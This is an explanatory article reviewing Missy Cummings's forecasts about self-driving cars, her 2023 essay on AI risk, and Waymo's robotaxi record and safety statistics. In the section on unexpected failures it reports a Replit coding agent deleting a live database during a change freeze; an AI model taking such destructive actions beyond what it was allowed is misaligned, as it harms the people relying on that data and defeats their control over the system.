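# Missy Cummings's forecasts about self-driving cars and how they turned out

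## What Cummings forecast between 2016 and 2023

Mary "Missy" Cummings is an American engineering professor who studies how people and automated machines work together, and one of the best-known skeptics of self-driving cars. Since 2016 she has told the US Senate, journalists and podcast audiences that cars that can drive themselves everywhere are much further off than the industry says. Her forecasts concern both when driverless taxis would work in limited areas and when a car could drive itself anywhere, in any conditions. People who quote her often merge these two questions.

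Cummings served in the Navy from 1988 to 1999. In 1994 she became one of the first women selected to fly the F/A-18 Hornet, a heavily computerized fighter jet (Carnegie Council, 2021). She told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that an average of one person a month died during her three years on the F/A-18, and she attributes all of those deaths to problems between pilots and machines. She left to take a doctorate in systems engineering, taught at MIT for ten years and then moved to Duke University, where she directed the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory. She then advised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, from late 2021 to early 2023. George Mason University's *From ChatGPT to Tesla's Autopilot* (2023) says this gave her a close view of Tesla's cars in particular. She now directs the autonomy and robotics center at George Mason.

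### Levels, operating areas and remote assistance

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International:

- Level 0: a human does all the driving.
- Level 1: the car controls either its steering or its speed.
- Level 2, or driver assistance: the car steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road and stay ready to take over.
- Level 3: the car drives itself in set conditions, and the human may look away but must take over when the car signals.
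- Level 4: the car does all the driving with no human supervising, but only in set places and conditions.
- Level 5, or full autonomy: the car can drive anywhere a competent human could, in all conditions. No such car exists yet.

The limits on where and when a Level 4 car can drive make up its operating area. The newsletter Every lists certain roads, times and weather as typical limits. A robotaxi, which carries passengers with no human driver at the wheel, is a Level 4 car. A company can expand its operating area city by city without ever reaching Level 5, so success with robotaxis does not by itself show whether cars will be able to drive everywhere.

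Driverless cars also depend on remote assistance staff, who advise a car when its software cannot determine what to do. Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scienceline (2024) that these workers are "not regulated as drivers, but they can cause crashes", and that no federal law requires them to hold even a driver's license. Cummings has long treated these workers as a hidden cost of the business. She also cites them as a reason to say the cars are not autonomous at all.

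### The Senate testimony of March 2016

On March 15, 2016, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on self-driving cars, *Hands Off* (2016). The committee's notice lists Cummings, then at Duke, alongside witnesses from Google, General Motors, the parts maker Delphi and the ride-hailing company Lyft. In her written testimony, she objected to "a rush to field systems that are absolutely not ready for widespread deployment" and said they were certainly not ready to operate without a human in the driver's seat. She called it "a huge leap" from useful steps such as automated parking and lane changing to a car that could drive safely in all possible conditions.

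She listed bad weather first among the obstacles, citing standing water, drizzle, sudden downpours and snow. She thought it would do more harm when combined with the cars' inability to follow a police officer's gestures. She also warned that a hacker could feed a car false GPS signals and steer it off course. Drivers who carried GPS jammers to hide their own movements would disrupt the cars around them, and a $60 laser device could make a car register objects that were not there. She expected pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers to learn to provoke or block the cars' reactions, either to get ahead of them or for fun. She added that no one had settled who could use the images and travel records the cars would collect.

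Cummings was most critical of the industry's testing. She called the industry "woefully deficient" in testing, or at least in publishing its test plans and results, and said it offered demonstrations where engineers would expect rigorous trials. She said that Google advertised 2 million miles without an accident, a distance New York's taxis cover in a day and a half, and cited an estimate that proving safety would take 275 million miles without a death. Her figures for Google were wrong. Urmson (2016), the director of Google's self-driving project, told the same hearing in his written statement, *Hands Off*, that the cars had driven 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode and had 17 minor crashes, most of which he attributed to other drivers. The lower mileage strengthens her argument that Google had not driven far enough to prove its cars were safe.

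Cummings told Congress that she "wholeheartedly" supported research, development and road testing of self-driving cars, and gave human distraction as a good reason to pursue them. She wanted NHTSA to lead a testing program built around corner cases, the extreme conditions in which a system is most likely to fail. Manufacturers would have to disclose how they tested their cars and publish the data for outside experts to check before anyone certified the cars. She modeled this on aviation, where the federal regulator requires verifiable evidence before an airliner may land itself. Until such evidence existed for self-driving cars, she backed a recent California ruling that required a human in the driver's seat. But she doubted that NHTSA or any other agency had enough people who understood the technology.

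Her support for a human at the wheel is in tension with her own research. In a 2014 article attached to her testimony, she and Jason Ryan of MIT argued that automation bores people and that bored people stop paying attention. Google had noticed the same weakness and decided in 2013 to build a car that would never need a driver. Urmson told the senators that drivers in Google's own tests could not be trusted to switch in and out of driving, and that in a study for NHTSA some had needed up to 17 seconds to take back control. Cummings and Ryan instead wanted to keep driverless cars from unrestricted use on public roads until tests showed that designers had dealt with the problem. They did expect that cars would eventually need no driver, but only "in the distant future".

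### What Google and General Motors expected

Urmson gave the committee no delivery date. He said that Google wanted to try other cities with different weather and terrain, run pilot programs and, if the technology developed as hoped, bring it to the public with partners. He asked for quick federal action to give the Secretary of Transportation a new power to approve designs at least as safe as existing standards required, in place of a patchwork of state laws. He had been more specific about timing a few days earlier, in a talk at the SXSW festival in Texas. The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016) reported that the wait could be as long as 30 years, depending on where a person lived. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that Google had dropped a forecast of fully autonomous cars within five years and now spoke of five to 30 years, depending on driving conditions.

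Ableson (2016), General Motors' head of strategy, said in *Statement to U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science & Transportation* that the sensors and computers needed "significant technological advancements" before universal deployment. He saw a controlled ride-sharing project with Lyft as the next step. Korosec (2016) reported in *GM's First Self-Driving Cars Will Still Be Driven by Humans* that Ableson, under questioning, said the first cars would appear within a couple of years and would have drivers in them. The date for removing the drivers would depend on the technology and on what regulators agreed to.

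Cummings and the companies disagreed less about the state of the technology than the headlines suggested. Nobody at the hearing promised a car that could go anywhere by a given year. Their disagreement was over regulation. Lowy (2016) reported in that day's Associated Press article, *Self-driving cars are 'absolutely not' ready for deployment*, that Cummings was the only witness to say the government should set minimum standards for privacy and protection against hacking. The Drive's *What You Need to Know About the Senate's Hearing on Autonomous Driving* mentioned bolder predictions, made outside the hearing, that self-piloted cars would be on retail sale by 2025.

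The terms used at the time also made the question less clear. Urmson described Google's goal as "Level 4", but he meant the 2013 NHTSA scale, which had no fifth level, so the same label could cover a driverless taxi confined to one suburb and a car able to cross the country in a snowstorm. Google did distinguish easy places from hard ones when it spoke of five to 30 years, but Cummings did not say in her testimony whether a small driverless service in a dry, well-mapped town might come sooner than services elsewhere.

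### The later forecasts, in order

At the 2017 GeekWire Summit, a technology conference, Cummings explained why she thought cars were the hardest form of transport to automate. She said that machines handle uncertainty badly and that roads are full of it. GeekWire quoted her as saying that in the air "there are not 50 other people of questionable intelligence driving closely to you". She showed the audience a moving van that a computer vision program had labeled as several vehicles, a person and other objects. Her main test for autonomy is still judgment under uncertainty, which means choosing a sensible action when information is missing or the situation is new. She thought people and machines should work together for the time being. GeekWire's report of the talk doesn't include a date for driverless cars.

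Cummings first gave a forecast with a number a year later, when Martin (2018) interviewed her for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The group published the interview, *When Will Autonomous Vehicles be Safe Enough*, on September 25, 2018. Cummings said that she would like to see driverless cars in place in five years, but "we're just not there". She agreed when Martin asked whether she was pessimistic about that target, but said it was "not a discrete yes or no answer" because emergency braking and lane detection would keep improving. She said "we're still a good 15-20 years from" the service most people had in mind, in which a customer calls a car by phone, gets into the back seat and rides to Las Vegas.

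The forecast is more precise than most of hers, but it leaves out where the ride begins. The trip from Los Angeles is about 270 miles, mostly on desert highway, and a Level 4 car with a large operating area could make it. Starting from North Carolina, where Cummings then lived, the car would have to cross most of the continent in any weather. She also said she would be satisfied if self-driving cars were reliably 10 percent safer than human drivers, although she thought nobody yet knew how to define safety for these cars.

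Some people in the industry gave longer timelines than Cummings did. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* reports that Urmson, who by 2019 had left Google and founded the self-driving company Aurora, told *Slate* that robots would be on the road in a handful of cities and towns in about five to ten years, and everywhere in 30 to 50 years. He was estimating how long the cars would take to spread, while Cummings was estimating when a certain trip would become possible, so the two forecasts do not measure quite the same thing. Even so, his forecast makes it hard to call her estimate of 15 to 20 years an outlier.

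In May 2019, Cummings said in the podcast episode *The Truth About Autonomy* (Azhar, 2019), "We're not even close to developing fully driverless cars." The remark, which the podcast used to advertise the episode, includes no number or definition of "fully driverless".

She was much more concrete in June 2021 on the comedian Adam Conover's podcast *Factually*, which Earwolf transcribed as *Why Self-Driving Cars Aren't Coming Any Time Soon with Dr. Missy Cummings* (2021). She did not rule out self-driving in the next couple of years, but said it would come in smaller markets and limited applications, a long way from the dream of telling a car to go to Las Vegas. She expected slow driverless shuttles and delivery robots to become a reality in limited areas in the next five to ten years, traveling below 25 miles per hour on short, well-mapped routes such as the one from the Las Vegas airport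 to the Strip. She added that the Southwest, where no snow can cover a stop sign, would "maybe at a stretch" have "some very limited robo taxi applications" like the one Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, already had.

In that conversation, her doubts about robotaxis were as much economic as technical. An orange traffic cone had recently stranded a Waymo car with a passenger aboard, and she guessed that five to seven people had taken part in the rescue. She argued that staff in remote operations centers need more skill than drivers and cost more, so a company might remove the driver and still lose money. She left open whether robotaxis could ever grow and make a profit. She also predicted in passing that there would be "a lot of long faces" in the industry within one or two years, and that self-driving cars were "not going to be here in the next five years", at least in the form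 companies were selling.

Three months later she gave an interview to McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, titled *From fighter pilot to robotics pioneer*. It came out on September 22, 2021, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2021), which highlighted her description of herself as the Eeyore of the field, after the gloomy donkey in Winnie-the-Pooh. She said that Waymo and its rival Cruise were still struggling to make the technology safe enough for commercial robotaxis, and added, "We're not going to get this anytime soon." She said cars would have to reason under uncertainty, or at least fail gracefully, and that she had seen no real advance toward that.

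A few minutes later she softened her forecast. She said the race might yield slow shuttles and "maybe some very limited geo-fenced operations for robo-taxis", meaning taxis that stay inside a boundary on a digital map, but not the "full reach" that the car companies, Cruise and Waymo expected. Read strictly, her earlier statement meant that even a commercial robotaxi service was far off, while her later one allowed for a small service. People can therefore quote this interview to argue either that she was right about robotaxis or that she was wrong.

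She made her last forecast of the period after leaving NHTSA. In an interview that IEEE Spectrum published in May 2023, she said that cars able to handle all conditions (Level 5) would not come in her lifetime. George Mason University (2023) publicized a different passage, in which she complained about cars that are sold with "self-driving capability" but don't do what the buyer expects. In 2021 she had used her lifetime as the timescale only for other machines. She told Conover that robots would not do surgery on their own in her lifetime, and she told McKinsey that airliners would carry a human captain for at least that long.

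### Which forecasts can be scored

Five of these statements about cars and the car industry come with a number of years. All five are from two interviews.

| Interview | Forecast | Falls due | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin, September 2018 | Driverless cars will probably not be in place within 5 years | September 2023 | General use |
| Martin, September 2018 | A car hailed by phone can take a passenger to Las Vegas in 15–20 years | 2033–2038 | Long trips, perhaps everywhere |
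| Earwolf, June 2021 | "Long faces" in the industry within 1–2 years | June 2022–June 2023 | Business |
| Earwolf, June 2021 | Slow shuttles, delivery robots and, at a stretch, very limited robotaxis in 5–10 years | 2026–2031 | Limited areas |
| Earwolf, June 2021 | No self-driving cars of the kind on offer within 5 years | June 2026 | Everywhere |

The rest are hard to score because no event could prove them wrong by a known date. "Absolutely not ready" described the cars of March 2016, so later progress could not make it false. A reader in 2019 could have taken "not even close" to mean three years or thirty. "Not in my lifetime" has an end point, but Cummings was born in 1966, so it implies a wait of decades. She attached no probability to any of these forecasts, so a listener cannot tell whether she was nearly certain or had a hunch.

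Even the forecasts with dates are vague. Cummings never said how many cities, cars or trips would take a robotaxi service beyond "very limited". Her five-to-ten-year window is also odd, because she said Waymo was already running such a service. The window makes more sense as a guess about how far such services would expand than about when they would start. On that reading, rapid growth across many cities before 2031 would be evidence against her forecast, while a handful of small services in dry places would support it.

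Her claim narrowed in one respect. In 2016 she opposed taking the human out of the driver's seat and made no exception for easy places. By 2021 she made an exception for small services in the Southwest, a modest concession because Waymo had already begun carrying passengers there without drivers. Her forecast for cars that can go everywhere became more pessimistic, if it changed at all. She first put the ride to Las Vegas 15 or 20 years away, and later said a car that copes with all conditions would not arrive in her lifetime. She gave no date for an outcome between these two, in which robotaxis serve dozens of large cities but still cannot go everywhere. She said only that she doubted the companies could afford the staff.

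## The 2023 essay on what self-driving cars show about AI risk

In July 2023, a few months after leaving NHTSA, Cummings published *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* in IEEE Spectrum, applying what she had learned about cars to AI in general. The essay appeared during the boom in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and its premise is that they work on the same principles as the software that drives cars. A language model predicts the next word from patterns in its training data, much as a driving system predicts the next steering or braking command. She argued that neither understands the situation or accounts for unobserved things that a person would consider. Errors are more dangerous in a car, where they can kill people rather than just produce nonsense. She linked automotive AI to at least 25 deaths in the United States, a total that covers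 driver assistance as well as driverless cars.

Cummings drew five lessons from crashes and traffic jams, most of which involved Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary then running robotaxis in San Francisco. In her slides for a talk, *Deploying AI*, she presents the same five as lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

### Skill, rules, knowledge and expertise

The essay barely explains why statistical guessing should fall short. Cummings (2021) made the technical case earlier, in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, where she argued that machine learning does only half of the reasoning that driving requires. It works from the bottom up, building a picture of the world from sensor data. People also reason from the top down, using experience and expectation to fill in what their senses miss. When snow covers part of a lane line, a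 driver infers where the rest of it runs, but a vision program may fail because the edges it detects no longer match the pattern it learned. Cummings called this weakness brittleness.

She then ranked tasks by how much uncertainty they involve, extending a scheme that the engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. Her examples fit together as a single drive toward a junction:

- **Skill:** The driver keeps the car between the lane lines. With practice this becomes automatic, and all the necessary information is in view.
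- **Rules:** The driver sees a stop sign and follows a stored procedure, slowing down and stopping in front of it. The driver has to recognize which procedure applies.
- **Knowledge:** Branches hide part of the stop sign. The driver works out what it is from the part still showing, and then follows the same procedure.
- **Expertise:** Several signs at the junction contradict each other. No procedure covers this, so the driver has to use judgment.

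Machine learning does well at the skill end if the sensors are reliable. Cummings thought this explained the impressive demonstrations on sunny, well-marked roads. She accepted that most driving is of this kind, so a car could drive well for long stretches and still fail when it needed judgment. She cited a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas that collided with a truck in 2017. The truck's driver was backing up slowly and expected the shuttle to back up too, but the shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse.

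She also rejected combining machine learning with hand-written rules as a remedy. In her view, the rules would help with stop signs in plain sight, but the combined system would still lack the top-down reasoning that uncertain situations require. She concluded that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight, although she thought slow shuttles in protected areas might be worth having.

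The ranking describes how people reason, and it gives no way to measure how much uncertainty a machine can handle. Engineers can also make a task easier than its place in the ranking suggests. If a robotaxi's map records the stop sign hidden by branches, the car can stop without having to infer that the sign is there. That works only on streets a company has mapped, so it helps a Level 4 car far more than a Level 5 car, which is meant to drive anywhere. Her argument is therefore stronger against Level 5 cars than against robotaxis.

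### Coding errors and unexpected failures

The essay's first lesson is that human errors in coding replace human errors in driving. Supporters of self-driving cars often cite an NHTSA statistic that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes. Cummings pointed out that NHTSA's report described the driver's error as the last event in a chain and warned against treating it as the cause. Poor lighting or bad road design could have come earlier. Programmers also make mistakes of their own, long before anything goes wrong on the road. She listed four crashes she blamed on faulty software: a Pony.ai car that hit a sign, a TuSimple truck that hit a concrete barrier, and two involving Cruise. In a lecture that December, according to PSW Science's *The 2,486th Meeting of the Society* (2023), she traced a truck crash to software that had failed to clear a memory buffer.

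These crashes show that bad code can cause accidents. But the essay doesn't give the miles driven, so we can't tell from them whether software causes more accidents than drivers do. Unlike a driver's error, a coding error is present in every car running the same software, but one update can remove it from the whole fleet.

Her second lesson is that failures are hard to predict. Designers cannot model every possibility, and the same car can behave differently on the same road as the angle of the sun changes. Similarly, changing the order of words in a request can change a language model's reply. Her 2021 article cited more extreme laboratory results. Four black and white stickers on a stop sign made one vision program read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, and in another experiment, changing a single pixel made a program mislabel an object.

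Her main example from the road is phantom braking, in which an automated car brakes hard for no visible reason. She said experts had at first blamed drivers for following too closely. She thought this explanation was inadequate, given the complaints about Teslas and her estimate that self-driving cars had about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions. In mid-2023 she still called the cause a mystery.

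Her second lesson applies at least as well to AI agents, language models that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive apologized, said this should never have been possible, and announced an obvious safeguard the company had lacked until then, a separation between test and live databases.

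### The left turn and the bus

Cummings's third lesson is that probability estimates are no substitute for judgment under uncertainty. She drew it from a Cruise crash on June 3, 2022, in which a robotaxi was turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. By her account, it found a workable path between two cars, then braked hard halfway through and stopped in the intersection. It had predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would turn right, although the Prius was going too fast to turn. The Prius went straight and hit the robotaxi, injuring people in both cars.

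Cruise gave a different account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072*, which covers 80 copies of the driving software. The company attributed the braking to a safety feature called the reflexive planner. CarSifu's *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* quotes Cruise as saying that the car chose the option with the least potential for a serious collision, before the other car suddenly changed direction. Cruise added that a police report put most of the fault on the other driver, who was doing 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. According to Gizmodo Australia, the Prius was in a right-turn lane. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the software had made 123,560 unprotected left turns before the crash.

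Her criticism holds up against much of this defense. The prediction was wrong, and the Cruise car stopped where the Prius could hit it. But it is reasonable to expect a car in a right-turn lane to turn right, and the clue that the software missed was the Prius's speed. In her December lecture, Cummings described what appears to be the same crash and said that the company had not built in physics-based models, which might have prevented it. If checking whether the turn was physically possible would have been enough to prevent the crash, then the crash is better evidence of a missing component than of a permanent limit on statistical systems. Euronews (2022) reported that Cruise's immediate response was to temporarily stop its cars from making unprotected left turns and to reduce the area in which they could operate.

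Cummings's fourth lesson was that maintaining AI matters as much as creating it, and she illustrated it with another Cruise crash. On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible middle. The Drive (2023) put the speed at 10 mph. She wrote that Cruise's model had estimated the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected correct detections of it by lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. She used the crash to explain model drift, in which the patterns a model learned no longer match the world. Her example was a fleet that moves to a city with different buses.

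The recall filing describes a different mistake. According to the passage that InsideEVs quotes, the car at first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from the expected behavior of the hidden front section. It therefore predicted that the bus was still moving forward, and the car braked too late. The filing doesn't attribute the crash to a change in San Francisco's buses, and articulated buses were not new there. The crash is therefore poor evidence of drift, though good evidence for her second lesson. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the incident "unique" in a statement quoted by Claims Journal (2023). The company updated all its vehicles two days after the crash, according to NHTSA records, and the recall covered 300 copies of the software.

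Her general point about maintenance doesn't depend on the bus example. Roads change, and so do the facts that people ask chatbots about. Cummings wrote that a language model cannot learn about something new until it appears often enough in the training data. Developers have since eased that problem by letting models search the web, which gives them recent facts without retraining.

### Stalled cars and the end of Cruise

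The fifth lesson concerns effects on the wider system. A self-driving car stops when it cannot resolve its uncertainty. This is a sensible precaution for one car, but in a city with hundreds of them, stopped cars can block intersections and delay ambulances and fire engines. Cummings described a driver trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their remote operations center. In February 2023, a Waymo car held up traffic because someone had not fully closed its back door. She warned that residents might turn against the technology if a stalled car kept someone from reaching a hospital in time.

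Cummings has been inconsistent about why the cars stall. In the essay, she wrote that they rely on wireless connections to maintain their awareness of the road. According to the minutes of her December lecture, she called it a misconception that self-driving cars need the internet. A car can detect the road with its own sensors and still need a connection for remote assistance, and losing that assistance would be enough to explain the traffic jam. A power cut in San Francisco later stalled Waymo cars on a larger scale.

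Events soon added to her case. In August 2023 a Cruise car collided with a fire engine responding to an emergency, and a passenger went to the hospital. Hetzner (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets* that the company halved its San Francisco fleet. Earlier that month, the fire chief had complained that it was not her firefighters' job to "babysit" the cars.

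On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. NHTSA (2023) describes a recall of 950 units because the software could wrongly make a car pull over after a crash. Pulling over is normally good practice, but here it made the injuries worse, which is hard to foresee in testing. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company took all its driverless cars out of service. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it, and moved the work into driver assistance.

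Cruise's closure supports Cummings's view that companies "should not be left to police themselves". It also exposes a weakness in the essay, because both crashes she analyzed in detail, and the worst traffic jam, involved Cruise cars. She wrote that Waymo had similar problems with emergency crews, but she included no analysis of Waymo crashes and did not compare the two companies' records.

### More oversight, but no pause

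Cummings wanted regulators to define where and how companies could use AI systems, issue permits on that basis and set limits when there were clear safety risks. She did not want to ban self-driving cars, and she called it "irresponsible" to demand a ban or even a pause on AI. Four months earlier, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

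She blamed the lack of regulation partly on industry pressure and partly on the government's shortage of technical staff, which she had raised in 2016. Her remedies included better pay, placements for government staff in university labs, and scholarships for students who agreed to work in government after graduating. She complained that the debate was dominated by companies with a conflict of interest and by "Chicken Littles who claim machines have achieved the ability to outsmart humans".

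Others have since reached similar conclusions about safety-critical uses. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concluded that machine learning brings uncertainty that requires new approaches. New Lines Institute (2026), a policy research group, argued that general-purpose models still could not meet the standard for safety-critical work and called for guarantees on their performance. Both positions are compatible with rapid progress, because models can become more capable on average without their performance being guaranteed.

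### How far cars resemble language models

The comparison fits a self-driving car's neural networks better than its other parts. The networks identify objects and predict what other road users will do, and these are statistical guesses of the kind Cummings had in mind. But lidar measures the distance to an object even if the software can't identify it, a detailed map supplies facts about the road, and engineers can add fixed safety rules that override a bad plan. The chatbots of 2023 had few comparable checks on their output.

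This design also makes failures easier to investigate. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI*, a commentary from August 2023, said Cruise's data could show when its car detected the fire engine and which planning modules it used. It expected Tesla to be able to show much less, and preferred systems built from separate parts to a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving. It attributed most of Cruise's mistakes to situations outside the training data, which was close to Cummings's diagnosis. But it was more optimistic, and argued that cities should accept new kinds of failure in exchange for less drunk and distracted driving.

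Self-driving cars and language models have since become more alike. In October 2024 Waymo researchers presented EMMA, a driving model built on Google's Gemini language model. It takes camera images and writes a planned path as text, so its driving decisions are predictions of the next words. EMMA was a research project and could not use lidar or radar, but it weakens the objection that the two technologies have little in common. It also complicates her argument, because a model trained on much of the internet can apply general knowledge that earlier vision programs lacked to an unfamiliar scene.

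### Whether language models can handle missing information

Her most testable statement about language models is in the third lesson. She compared them with IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that had disappointed in its promised medical uses. She wrote that the underlying models "simply cannot cope with a lack of information" and could not judge whether their own estimates were good enough.

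Medicine has since provided a direct test. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that directs language models to act as a panel of doctors. Earlier tests had usually given an AI the whole case at once. MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, revising its hypotheses as the answers came in, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). It also had to decide when it had enough evidence to commit to a diagnosis, according to the benchmark paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025).

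EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent. Much of the system's accuracy must have come from the underlying models, though Cummings could credit the software directing them. In the 2025 paper, that software raised the accuracy of ordinary models by an average of 11 percentage points, far less than the 33-point gap between the system and the physicians.

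These were simulations that compared the system with individual physicians, not with the specialist teams who would normally handle such unusual cases. They did not measure whether patients got better. A second study used real hospital records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on emergency cases in Boston, at three points from triage to hospital admission. Doctors know least at triage, so that stage is most relevant to her claim. The model worked only from written documentation, as Smithsonian Magazine noted, and did not have to examine anyone.

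Models do less well at admitting ignorance. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models questions that had no known answer, left out essential details or rested on false premises. Extra training in reasoning made the models worse at declining to answer, by 24 percent on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and three colleagues, argues that models guess because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", which leads developers to reward guessing. Models can guess less often, however. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 percent of the time and was wrong 26 percent of the time, while the older o4-mini declined 1 percent of the time and was wrong 75 percent of the time.

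So her claim is wrong as a general statement about language models. They can seek out missing information and can learn to withhold an answer when they don't have it, though they do both unreliably. Both are harder to do when driving. A diagnostic system can order another test before committing to a diagnosis, but a car halfway through a left turn has only a second or two, and stopping to wait for more information may be the most dangerous thing it can do.

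## How the forecasts compare with Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo's driverless cars are now open to the public in 14 American cities. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the newest are Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which Waymo began opening to riders in September. Nine months earlier, it served five areas with just over 2,500 cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put the fleet at about 4,000 cars in October and cited a report that Waymo wanted 8,000 by the end of the year.

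California's regulator collects ride counts, and Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day. It drove nearly half of its miles without a passenger. Waymo says it had logged 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

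Waymo's service has grown well beyond the "very limited" robotaxis Cummings allowed for in 2021, and it did so at the very start of her five-to-ten-year window. But every ride still takes place inside an operating area, so this growth is evidence only against her forecast for limited areas.

### The obstacles she listed in 2016

Cummings put weather first on her list for the Senate. Rain has not kept Waymo out of Atlanta or Tampa, where downpours are common. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that 2 of Waymo's 64 more serious driverless crashes through 2024 happened on wet roads. That is 3 percent, compared with 5 percent for human drivers. They had no figures for miles driven in the rain, so the comparison doesn't show whether Waymo or human drivers handle rain better.

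Waymo's safety in snow is still largely untested. Its safety figures cover five areas, none of which gets much snow. Denver does, but Waymo opened to the public there too recently to have a full winter of results. A ride to Las Vegas would also need freeways, where Waymo began taking passengers only in November 2025. The company says it still has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison.

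Cummings also said self-driving cars could not follow a police officer's gestures. In 2019 Waymo released a video of one of its cars doing so at an Arizona junction where the traffic lights had failed. One video shows that it is possible, but Waymo's safety data does not measure how reliably the cars do it.

The GPS attacks she feared are less of a threat to a car that can find its position by matching sensor readings to a stored map. A cheap laser might still fool a lidar, but the car can check that reading against its other sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls using several kinds of sensor "indispensable". She was right that people would learn to block the cars. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Her question about who may use the cars' recordings still matters, because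 police have obtained video from them with warrants.

Her harshest criticism was that companies published too little evidence. Waymo now voluntarily publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, which allowed IIHS to check its record. The federal Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo's competitors have not released enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate their crash rates.

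### The test of 275 million miles

In 2016, Cummings cited an estimate by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, that proving safety would take 275 million miles without a death. Their calculation uses the chance that a fleet with a true death rate of *r* per mile drives *n* miles without a death. That chance is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a death, the 95 percent upper limit on the fleet's death rate is about 3/*n*.

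If self-driving cars travel *n* miles without a death, the upper 95% confidence limit on their death rate is about 3/*n* per mile. Setting that limit equal to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo was 3.7 million miles short of the mark at the end of June 2026 and was driving millions of miles a week, so it has since passed it. The human rate has also changed. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, gives a national rate of 1.20 for 2024, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles. Local rates also differ, and APM Research Lab's *Ten Across* gives 1.73 for Arizona in 2023.

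But the test also requires that nobody dies, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. That September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, and another driver then struck and killed the motorcyclist. Neither death appears to have been the Waymo car's fault. Leaving them out would still bias the comparison in Waymo's favor, because the human rate includes every death, regardless of fault.

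Two deaths raise the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 6.3/*n*, so at the original human rate Waymo would need about 578 million miles. That requirement is too harsh, however, because the human rate is deaths per mile driven by all vehicles, while the Waymo count includes any fatal crash involving one of its cars. When two cars collide and one person dies, the human rate includes one death, but two vehicles have been in a fatal crash.

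The IIHS data allow a fairer comparison. They include 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. With that benchmark, a fleet with two fatal crashes needs about 286 million miles to pass the test, which Waymo probably reached during the summer. If there were no other fatal crashes, Waymo has just passed this corrected version of the test, but it is far short of passing the original version with both deaths counted.

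Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately in the places where it drives. But it reports 95 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. That is much stronger evidence than a count of one or two deaths, but the total combines years of driving by different versions of the software, so it cannot prove that the latest version is safe.

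### Two studies with opposite answers

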